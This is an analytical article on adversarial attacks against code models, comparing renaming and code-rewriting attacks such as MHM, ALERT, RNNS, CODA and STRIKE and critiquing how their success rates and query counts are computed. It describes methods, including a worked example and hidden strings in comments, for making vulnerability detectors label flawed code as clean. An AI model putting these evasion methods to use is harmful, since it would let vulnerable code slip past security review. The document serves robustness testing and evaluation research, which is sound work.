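# Comparing query budgets and success rates across attacks on code models

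## How an attack on a code model works and what its two headline numbers record

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns either a label for it or text describing it. Most models in this literature start from a general network such as CodeBERT, which was pre-trained on a large collection of programs and their accompanying English text. Researchers then fine-tune the network, meaning they continue training it on labelled examples of one task. An adversarial attack rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, looking for a version that the model gets wrong. The model under attack is called the victim model. Two fine-tuning runs of CodeBERT produce different weights, so the name alone does not identify a victim. Papers usually rank attacks by the share of programs on which they succeed and the number of calls to the victim they need.

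### The tasks, and why a new name should not matter

Papers on these attacks repeatedly use four tasks. In clone detection, the model receives two pieces of code and predicts whether they do the same thing. In vulnerability detection, it receives one function and predicts whether the function contains a security flaw. In authorship attribution, it picks who wrote a file from a fixed list of programmers. These three are classification tasks, in which the model assigns a probability to each possible label and outputs the most probable one. The fourth, code summarization, is a generation task, in which the model writes a short English description of what the code does.

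A compiler treats the name of a local variable as an arbitrary tag for a storage location. If a programmer renames the variable everywhere it occurs, choosing a name that nothing else in scope uses, the program computes exactly what it did before. A function with a buffer overflow still has the overflow, so its correct label stays the same, and a model that has learned what code does should repeat its answer.

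Models often fail to. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, give a small example from a vulnerability dataset of C functions:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

A victim model fine-tuned from CodeBERT classified this function correctly. ALERT, the attack introduced in the paper, changed the model's answer by renaming the variable `buffer` to `queue`. An older attack, MHM, also changed the answer by renaming the variable to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Both versions behave exactly like the original, but a human reviewer would accept the first far more readily.

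The likely cause is that names are useful clues during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced MHM in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, where they attacked classifiers that sort programs by the problem they solve. One program contained a variable called `sushu`, romanized Chinese for "prime number". Renaming it to `maxindex` made the classifier mislabel the program. The original name correlated strongly with the label, but changing it does not affect what the program does.

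Renaming identifiers is more likely to leave the correct answer unchanged for some tasks than for others. A vulnerability lies in what the code does, so new names should not affect it. But a programmer's naming habits are evidence of who wrote a file, and a summary takes much of its vocabulary from the names. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) repeat an objection raised about an earlier attack on summarization, that people will expect a different summary if the new names mean something very different.

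### The four parts of an attack

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks on English-language models, describes an attack as having four parts: a success criterion, a set of constraints, a pool of candidate changes and a search algorithm. This description applies to attacks on code models almost unchanged.

The success criterion is the test that ends the attack. In classification, the attack succeeds when the victim model's label differs from the correct one. Summaries have no single correct wording, so Du and colleagues use BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences between the model's summary and a human reference, and count the attack as successful when the score drops to 0. This criterion is strict about overlap, but it can count a sound paraphrase as a successful attack, because a paraphrase may share no four-word sequence with the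 reference.

Constraints define which rewrites are legitimate. When an attack renames an identifier, the new name must follow the language's rules for identifiers and must not collide with an existing name. Zhang and colleagues ran an attack built for English text, which ignores such rules, against one of their program classifiers. It fooled the classifier on 92.5% of 1,000 programs, but only 11.1% of the rewrites that fooled it were valid code, so its true success rate was 10.3%. MHM fooled the same classifier on 71.3% of the programs, and all of its rewrites were valid.

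The candidate pool is the set of replacement names left after the constraints are applied. ALERT uses a pre-trained code model to generate 60 replacements for each occurrence of a variable, and keeps the 30 closest in meaning to the original name. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced RNNS, which draws on a large collection of names from real code but admits only those whose vector representation has a cosine similarity above 0.85 to the original and whose length differs by less than 4. A larger or looser pool contains more ways to succeed, an effect that later experiments isolate.

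The search algorithm decides which candidates to try and in what order. An attack needs one because there are too many combinations to try them all. With *W* replaceable names and *T* candidates for each, there are (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 altered programs, so ten names with 30 candidates each give about 820 trillion.

### A small attack, counted call by call

The following attack is invented, as are all its probabilities. The victim is a vulnerability detector, and the program is a harmless function that adds up an array:

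```c
int sum_all(int *data, int count)
{
    int total = 0;
    while (count > 0) {
        count--;
        total += data[count];
    }
    return total;
}
```

The attacker may rename three identifiers and has two candidates for each: `items` or `values` for `data`, `size` or `num` for `count`, and `result` or `acc` for `total`. The attacker first ranks the identifiers by replacing each one with a meaningless placeholder and noting how far the probability of the correct label, "clean", falls. The attacker then starts renaming with the identifier that caused the largest drop.

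| Call | Program sent to the victim | Probability of "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | original | 0.90 |
| 2 | placeholder for `data` | 0.70 |
| 3 | placeholder for `count` | 0.60 |
| 4 | placeholder for `total` | 0.85 |
| 5 | `count` becomes `size` | 0.74 |
| 6 | `count` becomes `num` | 0.66 |
| 7 | `count` becomes `num`, `data` becomes `items` | 0.44 |

Calls 2 to 4 rank `count` first, then `data`, then `total`. Of the two new names for `count`, `num` lowers the probability of "clean" more, so the attacker keeps it and moves on to `data`. At call 7 that probability drops below one half, the victim predicts "vulnerable", and the attack stops without trying `values` or renaming `total`.

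The attack took seven calls in total, four of them before the first real renaming. If no candidate had worked, the attacker would have made ten calls: one for the original, three for the ranking and six for the candidates. Trying every combination would take 27 calls, including the one for the original. A greedy search without a ranking, which tests all remaining identifiers in every round, could take 13.

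The number of calls depends heavily on how the attacker ranks the identifiers. ALERT masks each occurrence of a variable separately and adds up the effects. The three names occur nine times in this function, so the ranking would take nine calls instead of three, and the successful attack would take 13 instead of seven. RNNS tests each variable with 16 fixed replacement names and measures how much the victim's probabilities vary. For three variables, this takes 48 calls before the search begins.

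A failed attack can use far more queries than a successful one. If ALERT's greedy search fails, a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and mutates sets of renamings. For a program with three variables, Yang and colleagues' settings allow up to 15 rounds of 64 new variants each. That is 960 further evaluations (calculated from their settings), each of which needs the victim model's confidence.

### What the attacker can see

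All of these searches depend on the probabilities in the right-hand column of the table. An attacker who sees them has score-based access. An attacker who sees only the final answer has label-only access, and in the example above would have received "clean" six times in a row and could not have told that `count` mattered more than `total` or that `num` worked better than `size`. A call count from a score-based attack is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would need against a service that returns only labels. Both kinds of access are black-box, since the attacker cannot inspect the victim model's weights. White-box attackers can inspect the weights and use gradients to choose their changes.

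In summarization, the attacker's feedback is instead the generated text. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, score that text by its BLEU against the reference summary. A benchmark's owner has that reference, but an outside attacker normally does not, so the researchers present their work as controlled robustness testing and do not claim to have shown an attack on a live service.

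### The two numbers and the cap

Suppose an attacker works on *n* inputs. For input *i*, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *q*ᵢ be the number of calls to the victim. Then:

ASR = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

AMQ = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ) / *n*

ASR is the attack success rate and AMQ is the average number of model queries, which the RNNS paper calls query times (QT). *n* is the number of eligible inputs, usually those the victim handled correctly before any change. Yang and colleagues also require at least one local variable. The correctness requirement alone can exclude many inputs. Their CodeBERT victim was 63.76% accurate on 2,732 test functions for vulnerability detection, so at most about 1,740 could enter the score. Papers differ in how they choose the denominator and treat failed attempts, and those choices alone can change both numbers.

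A query cap *B* is the largest number of calls the attacker may spend on one input. If success has not come by then, the input counts as a failure:

ASR(*B*) = (number of inputs with *s*ᵢ = 1 and *q*ᵢ ≤ *B*) / *n*

If the attack succeeds on one program after seven calls, as above, and fails on a second after using all ten, its ASR is 50% and its AMQ is 8.5. Under a cap of six calls, the same attack fails on both programs, so its AMQ improves to 6 while its ASR drops to 0%. Not every paper sets a cap in calls. Yang and colleagues limited their searches by iterations, stopping MHM after 100, and an iteration of one attack may use a different number of calls than an iteration of another.

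The two metrics are also linked because an attack stops once it succeeds, so one that succeeds quickly on most inputs makes fewer calls than one that has to try all its candidates. Du and colleagues give this as the reason the attacks they tested needed fewer calls on summarization models, which broke easily, than on classifiers. A low AMQ can therefore reflect a weak victim model as much as an efficient search.

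AMQ counts only calls to the victim model. Many attacks also use a second model to propose names or compare their meanings, and that model's computation is reflected only in the running time, if the paper reports it.

### The attacks by name

MHM (2020) picks a variable and a new name at random, then decides by a weighted coin toss whether to keep the change. The probability of keeping it is the smaller of 1 and the ratio

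(1 − new probability of the correct label) / (1 − current probability of the correct label).

If a renaming lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 and the attack always keeps the change. The reverse step has a ratio of 0.5, so the attack keeps it half the time, which lets the search escape dead ends.

Several later attacks replace the random choice of variable with a ranking. ACCENT, from *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021), targets models that write comments for code. It finds the best of the five nearest names for each identifier, then makes the substitutions in ranked order. WIR-Random (2022) ranks identifiers much as the invented attack above does, then picks the replacements at random. ALERT (2022) combines the ranking with names that fit the context, searches greedily, and switches to its genetic algorithm if the greedy search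 fails.

BeamAttack (Du and colleagues, 2023) groups identifiers by the kind of statement they appear in, starts with the kinds that had proved most vulnerable, and keeps several partly renamed versions of the code as candidates at once. RNNS (2023) uses the results of earlier attempts to predict where in the space of names a better one should lie, then tests the names nearest to that point. ITGen, which Duan and colleagues used as a baseline in 2026, uses discrete Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new query based on the previous results.

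Other attacks change more than names. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) introduced CODA, which looks up training programs from the class that the victim model considers second most likely. It moves the target program towards them, first by equivalent changes of structure, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and then by renaming. CodeAttack (2023) uses the structure of code to find small edits that change a model's output. STRIKE (Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to insert inert lines, rewrite control structures and reorder independent statements, then applies greedy renaming.

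### Why anyone needs the numbers to be comparable

Someone who wants to test a model before deploying it has to choose one of these attacks, and calls to the model are the main expense of testing, according to Tian and colleagues. Du and colleagues made over 100 million calls for a study of some 150,000 attacked programs, which works out to very roughly 670 per program. If the model is behind a paid interface, a tester may care much more about the share of programs on which the attack succeeds within 200 calls than about the share on which it eventually succeeds. The number of calls also matters when hardening a model by training it on its own failures, because that requires attacking a large part of the training set.

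Researchers also need comparable numbers to tell whether a new search algorithm is an advance. Yoo and colleagues found that papers on text attacks often changed the search space along with the algorithm. One paper claimed that its sampling method beat a genetic algorithm, but it had dropped the constraints that kept the genetic algorithm's rewrites close to the original meaning. A higher success rate in such a comparison may come from a better search or from looser constraints, and the two headline numbers are not enough to tell which.

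## How counting rules change the numbers from a single run

A single run of one attack on one victim yields different success rates and query counts under different counting rules. Suppose a researcher logs, for each test input, whether the victim answered correctly at the start, whether the attack succeeded and how many queries it made. The success rate and average query count both depend on which inputs the researcher averages over and how they treat the inputs on which the attack failed.

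### Three success rates from one log

Duan and colleagues published enough detail to work this out for a real experiment. Their CodeBERT victim for vulnerability detection correctly classified 1,742 of the 2,732 test functions (905 vulnerable and 837 harmless) and got the other 990 wrong before any attack began. Duan and colleagues say the functions come from the Juliet C test suite, but the paper's split sizes and CodeBERT accuracy are identical to those that Yang and colleagues reported for functions from the FFmpeg and QEMU projects.

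ALERT, which renames variables, succeeded on 50.49% of the 1,742 eligible functions, or about 880. The same 880 successes support three different rates, all but the first calculated here from the published counts:

| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible inputs only | 880 / 1,742 | 50.5% |
| All test inputs | 880 / 2,732 | 32.2% |
| All test inputs, with initial errors as successes | (880 + 990) / 2,732 | 68.4% |

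The rate over eligible inputs measures how often the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one. Dividing the number of successful attacks by all test inputs gives the accuracy the victim lost, in percentage points. Adding the initial errors to the successful attacks before dividing gives the victim's total error rate under attack, which matters to someone who relies on the model and does not care whether an attacker caused a mistake.

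If *a* is the victim's accuracy before the attack and *p* is the success rate over eligible inputs, the other two rates are *a* × *p* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *p*). These are the lowest and highest of the three rates, and they differ by 1 − *a*, the victim's initial error rate. This gap is 36 percentage points for this victim, regardless of how good the attack is.

When the victim model is accurate, the counting rule hardly changes the success rate unless the attack is weak. The CodeBERT model that Du and colleagues attacked was 98.70% accurate on 4,000 Java functions from a different vulnerability benchmark, so it made only 52 initial errors. MHM succeeded on 57.12% of the eligible functions, which were those the model had classified correctly. Its rate would be 56.4% as a share of all 4,000 functions, or 57.7% if the initial errors also counted as successes. ALERT's rate on the same model was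 4.23%. Counting initial errors as successes would raise it to 5.5%, but nearly a quarter of those successes would be errors the model made without an attack.

The rule also affects the query count. STRIKE, Duan and colleagues' own attack, averaged 1,505 calls per eligible function against their CodeBERT victim. If the 990 initial errors counted as successes that took one call each, the average would fall to 960. STRIKE would appear to succeed more often with fewer calls, even though it had sent the victim the same programs.

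Most of these papers score only eligible inputs, so errors a weak victim model already makes do not count as successful attacks. Success rates against weak and strong models are still not directly comparable. A model that is right 64% of the time on a two-way choice probably gets some of those answers right only by a narrow margin, and a small change to the program can flip them.

### Inputs that drop out before the attack

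Besides misclassified programs, some studies exclude programs that the attack cannot change. Yang and colleagues required each program to have a local variable, and Du and colleagues skipped programs without identifiers when they tested renaming attacks. If a renaming attack succeeds on 45 of 100 correctly classified programs, and ten of the 100 have nothing to rename, its success rate is 50% without those ten and 45% with them. Leaving them out is fair when comparing two renaming attacks, since neither could change those programs. But an attack that inserts or reorders statements can work on all 100, so comparing its rate over 100 programs with a renaming attack's rate over 90 would favor the renaming attack.

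Code summarization needs a different rule because an attack succeeds when the BLEU score is 0. Without one, a summary that scored 0 before the attack would count as a success after one call. Duan and colleagues excluded such inputs. Du and colleagues describe skipping inputs that the victim model "classified incorrectly", a phrase with no obvious meaning for summaries.

Inputs can also drop out after the attack. Duan and colleagues compiled and ran the attacked functions to check that their behaviour had not changed, and managed this for 1,538 of the 1,742 eligible functions. On those 1,538, they confirmed a success rate of 97.57% for STRIKE, or about 1,501 functions. Counting the 204 unchecked functions as failures would lower the rate to 86%. The true rate is probably much nearer the published figure, but the researchers had direct evidence of success for only 86% of the eligible functions.

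### Counting only the flaws a detector caught

Someone trying to slip a flaw past a detector needs it to label vulnerable code as harmless. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, 837 of the 1,742 eligible functions were already harmless, and fooling the victim on one of those means causing a false alarm. Counting both kinds of error together barely changes their STRIKE results, since the attack succeeded on 99.23% of the vulnerable functions and 98.50% of the harmless ones. If an attack caused false alarms more easily than it hid flaws, the combined rate would overstate the danger.

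Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, used vulnerable functions only. They tested detectors built on large language models with 5,000 C and C++ functions, and hid short adversarial strings in places that should not affect how the code runs, such as comments, unused macros and branches that never execute. They divided successes by the number of vulnerable functions that the detector had caught before the attack. They also reported the loss of detections over all 5,000, so a reader can convert both results into counts:

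| Detector | Caught before the attack | Evaded | Success rate | Loss over all 5,000 | Still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1,121 | 1,114 | 99.38% | 22.28 points | 7 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 4,952 | 4,344 | 87.72% | 86.88 points | 608 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is more fragile than StarCoder2-15B by attack success rate. StarCoder2-15B lost almost four times as many detections because it detected far more flaws before the attack, and it still caught 608 afterwards, compared with seven for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A test set containing only vulnerable functions also doesn't show how many false alarms a detector raises, so a detector that flagged everything would start with a perfect score.

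Sun and colleagues' success rates in the table are also higher because they count a function as evaded if at least one of five attack variants worked. Five attempts that each succeed 40% of the time would together succeed 92% of the time if they were independent. Attempts on the same function are rarely independent, so the real gain is smaller, but a best-of-five rate is still not comparable to a single-attempt rate. Running a randomized attack several times and counting any success would inflate the rate in the same way. Duan and colleagues avoided this by averaging their three runs.

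The reported success rate also depends on how results are averaged over tasks. Yang and colleagues report that ALERT's success rates against CodeBERT were 53.62% on vulnerability detection, 27.79% on clone detection and 35.78% on authorship attribution, with a mean of 39.06%. That mean weights authorship attribution and clone detection equally, although authorship attribution has about a hundred eligible snippets and clone detection has up to 3,900 eligible pairs. Pooling the inputs instead gives roughly 35.8% and cuts ALERT's lead over a version of MHM that used the same candidate names from 14 points to about 11. These pooled figures are estimates based on the victim models' accuracies, which slightly overstate how many inputs were eligible.

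### What a failed attack costs

The average number of model queries (AMQ) mixes two quantities that behave very differently. Let *p* be the success rate, *c*ₛ the mean number of calls on inputs where the attack succeeds, and *c*f the mean number where it fails. Out of *n* inputs, *p* × *n* are successes and (1 − *p*) × *n* are failures, so the total number of calls is *p* × *n* × *c*ₛ + (1 − *p*) × *n* × *c*f. Dividing by *n* gives:

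AMQ = *p* × *c*ₛ + (1 − *p*) × *c*f

When an attack fails often, the second term dominates, and *c*f mostly reflects how long the attacker keeps trying before giving up. Here are two invented attacks on the same 100 eligible inputs:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 40, at 100 calls each | 60, at 300 calls each |
| Failures | 60, at 2,000 calls each | 40, at 500 calls each |
| Mean calls over successes only | 100 | 300 |
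| AMQ | 1,240 | 380 |

A paper that averaged over successes only would report that Attack A needed a third as many calls as Attack B. Over the whole run, Attack A made more than three times as many calls as Attack B and succeeded on 20 fewer programs.

Now suppose the attacker limits Attack A to 500 calls per program, and that all of its successes took fewer calls than that. The 60 failures now use 500 calls each, and the AMQ falls from 1,240 to 340, which is lower than Attack B's. The success rate is still 40% and the search method is the same. The AMQ falls only because the attack stops sooner on the programs where it fails.

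One of the attacks in Du and colleagues' study comes close to this extreme. StyleTransfer rewrites code without renaming anything, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and the researchers limited it to 500 variants per program. On clone detection it succeeded on 0.27% to 0.68% of inputs, depending on the victim, and its AMQ was between 497 and 499. Those averages almost entirely reflect the 500-query limit. If every failure used all 500 queries, the formula implies that successful attacks took an average of roughly 30 to 80 queries in all nine combinations of task and victim. Had the paper averaged over successes only, StyleTransfer would have looked like one of the attacks that needed the fewest queries.

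Other attacks have a query limit that depends on the program. RNNS tries up to 60 names in each of six rounds for every variable, and it uses 16 more calls per variable for ranking. A failed attack can therefore take up to 376 calls per variable, or about 1,130 for a program with three variables and 3,760 for one with ten. With the settings Du and colleagues used, MHM stops after 100 iterations of 30 candidates each, which is at most about 3,000 calls whatever the program's size. Failures would therefore take fewer calls for RNNS than for MHM on a test set of short functions, but could take more on a test set of long ones.

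### Queries per success

Dividing all the calls by the number of successes gives a single figure that includes the cost of failure:

queries per success = AMQ / *p* = *c*ₛ + *c*f × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Attack A needs 3,100 calls per success before the cap is applied and 850 after, while Attack B needs 633. Calls per success therefore ranks Attack B ahead in both cases, whereas the AMQ ranking changed with the cap. On clone detection with CodeBERT, StyleTransfer has a much lower AMQ than MHM (498 against 1,884), but the same results work out to about 119,000 calls per success for StyleTransfer and about 4,000 for MHM.

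The measure is undefined when an attack never succeeds and unstable when successes are rare. StyleTransfer's 119,000 is based on fewer than 20 successes, so a few more or fewer would change it by tens of thousands.

Queries per success also favors attackers who skip hard programs. Suppose an attacker makes two calls per program, one with the original and one with a single renaming, and succeeds on five of 100 programs. That is 40 calls per success, about a sixteenth of Attack B's figure, but the attack fails on the other 95 programs. A tester who needs to know how many programs are vulnerable would learn little from this attack, so queries per success makes sense only beside the success rate.

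The average also doesn't show how many calls each additional success takes. ALERT starts with a greedy search and runs a genetic algorithm only when that search fails. Yang and colleagues report that the greedy search alone made 82.57% fewer calls than the version of MHM they compared it with, and that the full attack made 49.62% fewer. Adding the genetic algorithm therefore almost tripled the number of calls, while the success rate averaged over their six victims rose from about 38% to 44%. By a rough calculation from these averages, each extra success took around a dozen times as many calls as a success in the greedy stage. Whether the extra successes justify those calls depends on the tester's purpose.

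### Failures as censored observations

When an attacker gives up on a program after 500 calls, the researcher knows only that the attack would have needed more than 500. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored. The same problem arises in medical studies when some patients are still alive at the end. Researchers estimating survival cannot leave those patients out or record them as having died on the last day of the study.

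Papers on attacks can make both mistakes. Duan and colleagues describe a clone-detection example in which STRIKE succeeded after 152 calls, while the four other attacks failed after 674 to 2,783 calls. Leaving out the failures would remove a hard program from the other attacks' averages. Recording 674 as the number of calls one of them needed would treat the point where it stopped as the point where it succeeded.

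Suppose four programs would need 10, 50, 400 and 3,000 calls. The attack never changes, and only the cap does:

| Cap | Success rate | Mean over successes | AMQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 30 | 65 |
| 500 | 75% | 153 | 240 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 865 | 865 |

The mean over successes rises from 30 to 865 because a larger cap lets harder programs into the average. AMQ rises too, but it has a precise meaning at each cap. It is the average of the smaller of two numbers, the calls a program needs and the cap. If ASR(*Q*) is the share of eligible inputs broken within *Q* calls, and every failed attack runs to the cap *B*, then:

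AMQ = (1 − ASR(0)) + (1 − ASR(1)) + … + (1 − ASR(*B* − 1))

Each term is the share of programs not yet broken after that many calls, which is also the share on which the attacker has to make another call. Plotting ASR(*Q*) against *Q* gives the success-query curve, and AMQ is the area above that curve up to the cap. Two attacks with very different curves can have the same AMQ. One might break many programs immediately and then no more, while the other breaks none for many calls and then nearly all of them.

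The median is the number of calls by which the attack has broken half the eligible programs. Once the attack has passed that point, raising the cap does not change the median. However, an attack that never reaches 50% has no median, and ALERT only just passed 50% in Duan and colleagues' experiment.

Not every failure is censored. Once an attack has tried every candidate in its pool, a higher cap on calls would not help. The small attack on `sum_all` described earlier would have run out of candidates after ten calls. A log should record whether each failed search ran out of candidates or calls, because only those that ran out of calls could succeed with a larger budget.

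The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in survival analysis, builds a curve from observations that stop at different points. At each step, it calculates the share of cases still under observation that do not reach the event, here a successful attack, and multiplies these shares together. It assumes that cases that drop out early are otherwise like those that stay, which is doubtful when the stopping point depends on the number of variables. Du and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed more often on programs with more identifiers, and RNNS and ALERT search longest on these programs. Setting the same cap on calls for every program avoids the problem, because successes up to the cap can then be counted directly.

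### Recovering the counts behind a percentage

When a test set is small, a reader can often work out which denominator a paper used. The authorship task has 132 test snippets. If 109 of them are eligible, the success rate can take only 110 values, about 0.92 points apart, so a percentage with two decimals usually matches only one whole-number count. ALERT's 35.78% against CodeBERT in Yang and colleagues' paper is 39 out of 109, and the other five authorship success rates in the same table are also whole counts out of 109. The genetic algorithm's gain on CodeBERT, from 30.28% to 35.78%, is six snippets, from 33 to 39.

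Yang and colleagues report 90.35% accuracy for their CodeBERT victim, which would mean about 119 correct answers out of 132, ten more than the recovered denominator. Their rule that a program must have a local variable could explain the difference, but the percentages are not enough to confirm this.

In the RNNS paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked victims with accuracies of 82.57%, 77.27% and 88.63% on the same 132 snippets. These correspond to 109, 102 and 117 correct answers, provided that the researchers cut off the extra decimals instead of rounding. Most of the success rates then match whole counts out of those totals:

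| Victim | Eligible snippets | ALERT | MHM | RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 109 | 34.98%, no match | 64.70%, no match | 73.39% = 80 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 102 | 58.82% = 60 | 75.49% = 77 | 80.39% = 82 |
| CodeT5 | 117 | 64.95% = 76 | 66.97%, no match | 71.79% = 84 |

Three entries do not fit. The two MHM figures match counts out of totals from other rows, since 66 out of 102 is 64.70% and 73 out of 109 is 66.97%. A random percentage would match a given total of about this size only around one time in a hundred, so two such matches are unlikely to be chance. They do not show how the figures were produced. No whole number out of any total up to 132 gives ALERT's 34.98%, so it cannot be the plain success rate of one run on any subset of these snippets.

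If MHM really succeeded on 66 of the 109 CodeBERT snippets and 73 of the 117 CodeT5 snippets, its rates would be 60.6% and 62.4%. RNNS would still lead in both rows, but on CodeT5 MHM would drop from second place to third, behind ALERT's 64.95%, and RNNS's lead over the runner-up would grow from 4.8 points to 6.8. The size of RNNS's advantage in these rows is therefore uncertain.

This kind of reconstruction works poorly on larger test sets. With 1,742 eligible functions, the possible rates are only 0.06 percentage points apart, and averaging over three runs, as Duan and colleagues did, produces values that no single count would give. Recomputing a table's averages is a simpler check that works at any size. Duan and colleagues report an average success rate of 61.10% for ALERT over their three vulnerability-detection victim models, but the three rates in the table, 50.49%, 62.46% and 76.36%,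 average 63.10%.

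## What the attack papers report, set side by side

The papers that introduced ALERT, CODA, RNNS, CodeAttack and STRIKE differ in their test data, victim models, eligible inputs and stopping rules. Yang and colleagues (ALERT), Tian and colleagues (CODA) and Zhang and colleagues (RNNS) attacked only classifiers. Jha and Reddy (2023) used CodeAttack against models that write code or text, and Duan and colleagues tested STRIKE on both kinds of model.

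### Conditions in five papers

| Attack | Test sets | CodeBERT before the attack | Eligible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT (2022) | Vulnerability: 2,732 C functions. Clones: 4,000 Java pairs. Authorship: 132 Python files | 63.76%, 96.97%, 90.35% | Classified correctly, with a local variable; number not stated |
| CodeAttack (2023) | Translation: 1,000 Java–C# pairs. Repair: 5,835 Java functions. Summarization: about 11,000 to 15,000 functions in each of three languages | CodeBLEU 71.16 (C# to Java) and 61.33 (repair); BLEU 19.76 (PHP summaries) | Not stated |
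| CODA (2023) | The same sizes as ALERT's, plus 10,395 C programs sorted by function and 6,764 C and C++ programs sorted by defect | 63.76%, 96.97%, 90.35%, 98.18%, 84.37% | Classified correctly; number not stated |
| RNNS (2023) | The same sizes as ALERT's, plus 163,000 programs sorted by the problem they solve | 63.76%, 96.97%, 82.57%, then 82.53% to 96.91% | Not stated |
| STRIKE (2026) | Vulnerability: 2,732 C functions. Clones: 4,000 Java pairs. Summarization: 10,955 functions | 63.76%, 96.32%; BLEU 18.75 | Classified correctly, or summary above BLEU 0; 1,742 for vulnerability, other numbers not stated |

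The scoring rules differ as well:

| Attack | Success | What ends a failing search | Queries on failed inputs | Query counts published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | Wrong label | In the genetic stage, 10 rounds or 5 per variable, whichever is larger | Not stated | Relative only |
| CodeAttack | CodeBLEU or BLEU falls by a set amount; amount not stated | Changes to 40% of tokens, with 50 initial candidates for each | Not stated | Absolute |
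| CODA | Wrong label | No pairs of identifiers left to try | Not stated | Relative only |
| RNNS | Wrong label | Six rounds of up to 60 names per variable | Not stated | Absolute |
| STRIKE | Wrong label, or a summary with BLEU 0 | Repeated rounds without progress | Counted | Absolute for STRIKE, mostly charts for its rivals |

None of the researchers set one cap on victim calls for every input.

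Of the five papers, only the one by Duan and colleagues gives the number of eligible inputs and makes clear whether queries on failed inputs count. It includes them, dividing all calls to the victim model by all attacked inputs. Yang, Tian, Zhang and their colleagues each define the count per input or over the whole eligible set, so they probably included failures too. Jha and Reddy define theirs as an average per sample, but later describe the same figures as the queries needed for a successful attack, which would exclude failures.

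Most of the victim models date from 2020 and 2021. Duan and colleagues also attacked two newer ones, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on vulnerability detection. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B was only 61.86% accurate before the attack, slightly below CodeBERT, so using a newer model did not make this a better test.

### Baselines that differ from the published attacks

Baselines named after the same published attack can differ between papers. Yang and colleagues made MHM choose from ALERT's candidate names and extended it from C to Python and Java. Zhang and colleagues describe an MHM that picks from 1,500 words in a fixed dictionary. The MHM success rates in these two papers therefore measure different attacks, and the candidate pool alone can change which attack performs better.

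Yang and colleagues also had to choose when MHM should stop, because its original paper gives no standard limit. They ran a pilot on 5% of the vulnerability test data, found that more than 95% of MHM's successes came within 100 iterations, and adopted that limit for all three tasks. The limit probably excluded fewer than 5% of MHM's successes on vulnerability detection, but the pilot did not cover Java methods or Python files, which may need longer searches.

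CARROT, a 2022 attack that renames identifiers and inserts dead code, appears as a baseline in the CODA experiments. Tian and colleagues extended it from C and C++ to Python and Java. CARROT also uses the victim model's gradients, which ALERT and CODA do not require, so its call count is for an attacker with more information.

Duan and colleagues ran ITGen, a 2025 attack, only on clone detection because its released code covers no other task. Its average success rate across three victim models was 20.65%, compared with 35.50% for STRIKE. They did not run BeamAttack on vulnerability detection because its released code relies on a preprocessed dataset and doesn't include the tools to preprocess another.

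Jha and Reddy compared CodeAttack only with TextFooler and BERT-Attack, both designed for English text, so their experiments share no attack with the other four papers. Those four all include ALERT, which makes it the best attack for comparing results across experimental conditions.

### What the query counts leave out

RNNS had a higher success rate than ALERT and MHM against all 18 victim models, but it made the fewest calls against only eight. MHM made the fewest against six and ALERT against four. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that RNNS beat both attacks in all cases on effectiveness and efficiency.

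RNNS does better when measured by queries per success. Against CodeBERT on clone detection, ALERT averaged 2,155 queries and succeeded on 28.67% of inputs, or about 7,500 queries per success. RNNS averaged 666 queries and succeeded on 46.50%, or about 1,430 per success. By the same calculation, RNNS ranks first against 14 of the 18 victim models in the table, and MHM ranks first against the other four, three of which are authorship models. This assumes that the published averages include failed attacks. If they cover only successes, dividing by the success rate is invalid and the ranking could change.

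CodeAttack's reported query counts seem too low for its method. The attacker first masks each token in the program in turn and queries the victim model to measure how much that token matters. The C# functions in the translation data average 46.16 tokens, so this ranking should take about 46 calls before the attacker tries any replacements. Yet Jha and Reddy report averages of only 36.84, 26.43 and 20.60 calls per input for their three victims when translating C# to Java. The test functions may be shorter than average, but they would have to be less than half as long to explain the lowest figure. More likely, the count leaves out the ranking calls or treats a batch of many programs as one query, but the paper doesn't specify which.

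If CodeAttack counted calls for TextFooler and BERT-Attack the same way as for its own attack, the order within the paper could still be right. But its 37 calls are not comparable with the hundreds that Zhang and colleagues report for RNNS.

Even a direct contradiction is hard to resolve when researchers publish only relative call counts. Tian and colleagues found that CODA made fewer calls than ALERT on every task and victim, averaging 78.58% fewer on CodeBERT. But on vulnerability detection, Duan and colleagues found that ALERT made the fewest calls of the three attacks they ran and CODA made the most.

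The reported results could differ because of the data, since CODA tries pairs of identifiers until it runs out and long programs supply more pairs. Or the researchers may have counted different calls. CODA chooses reference programs that the victim has already classified correctly, and those predictions are also calls to the victim. Absolute counts for each stage would show which explanation is right.

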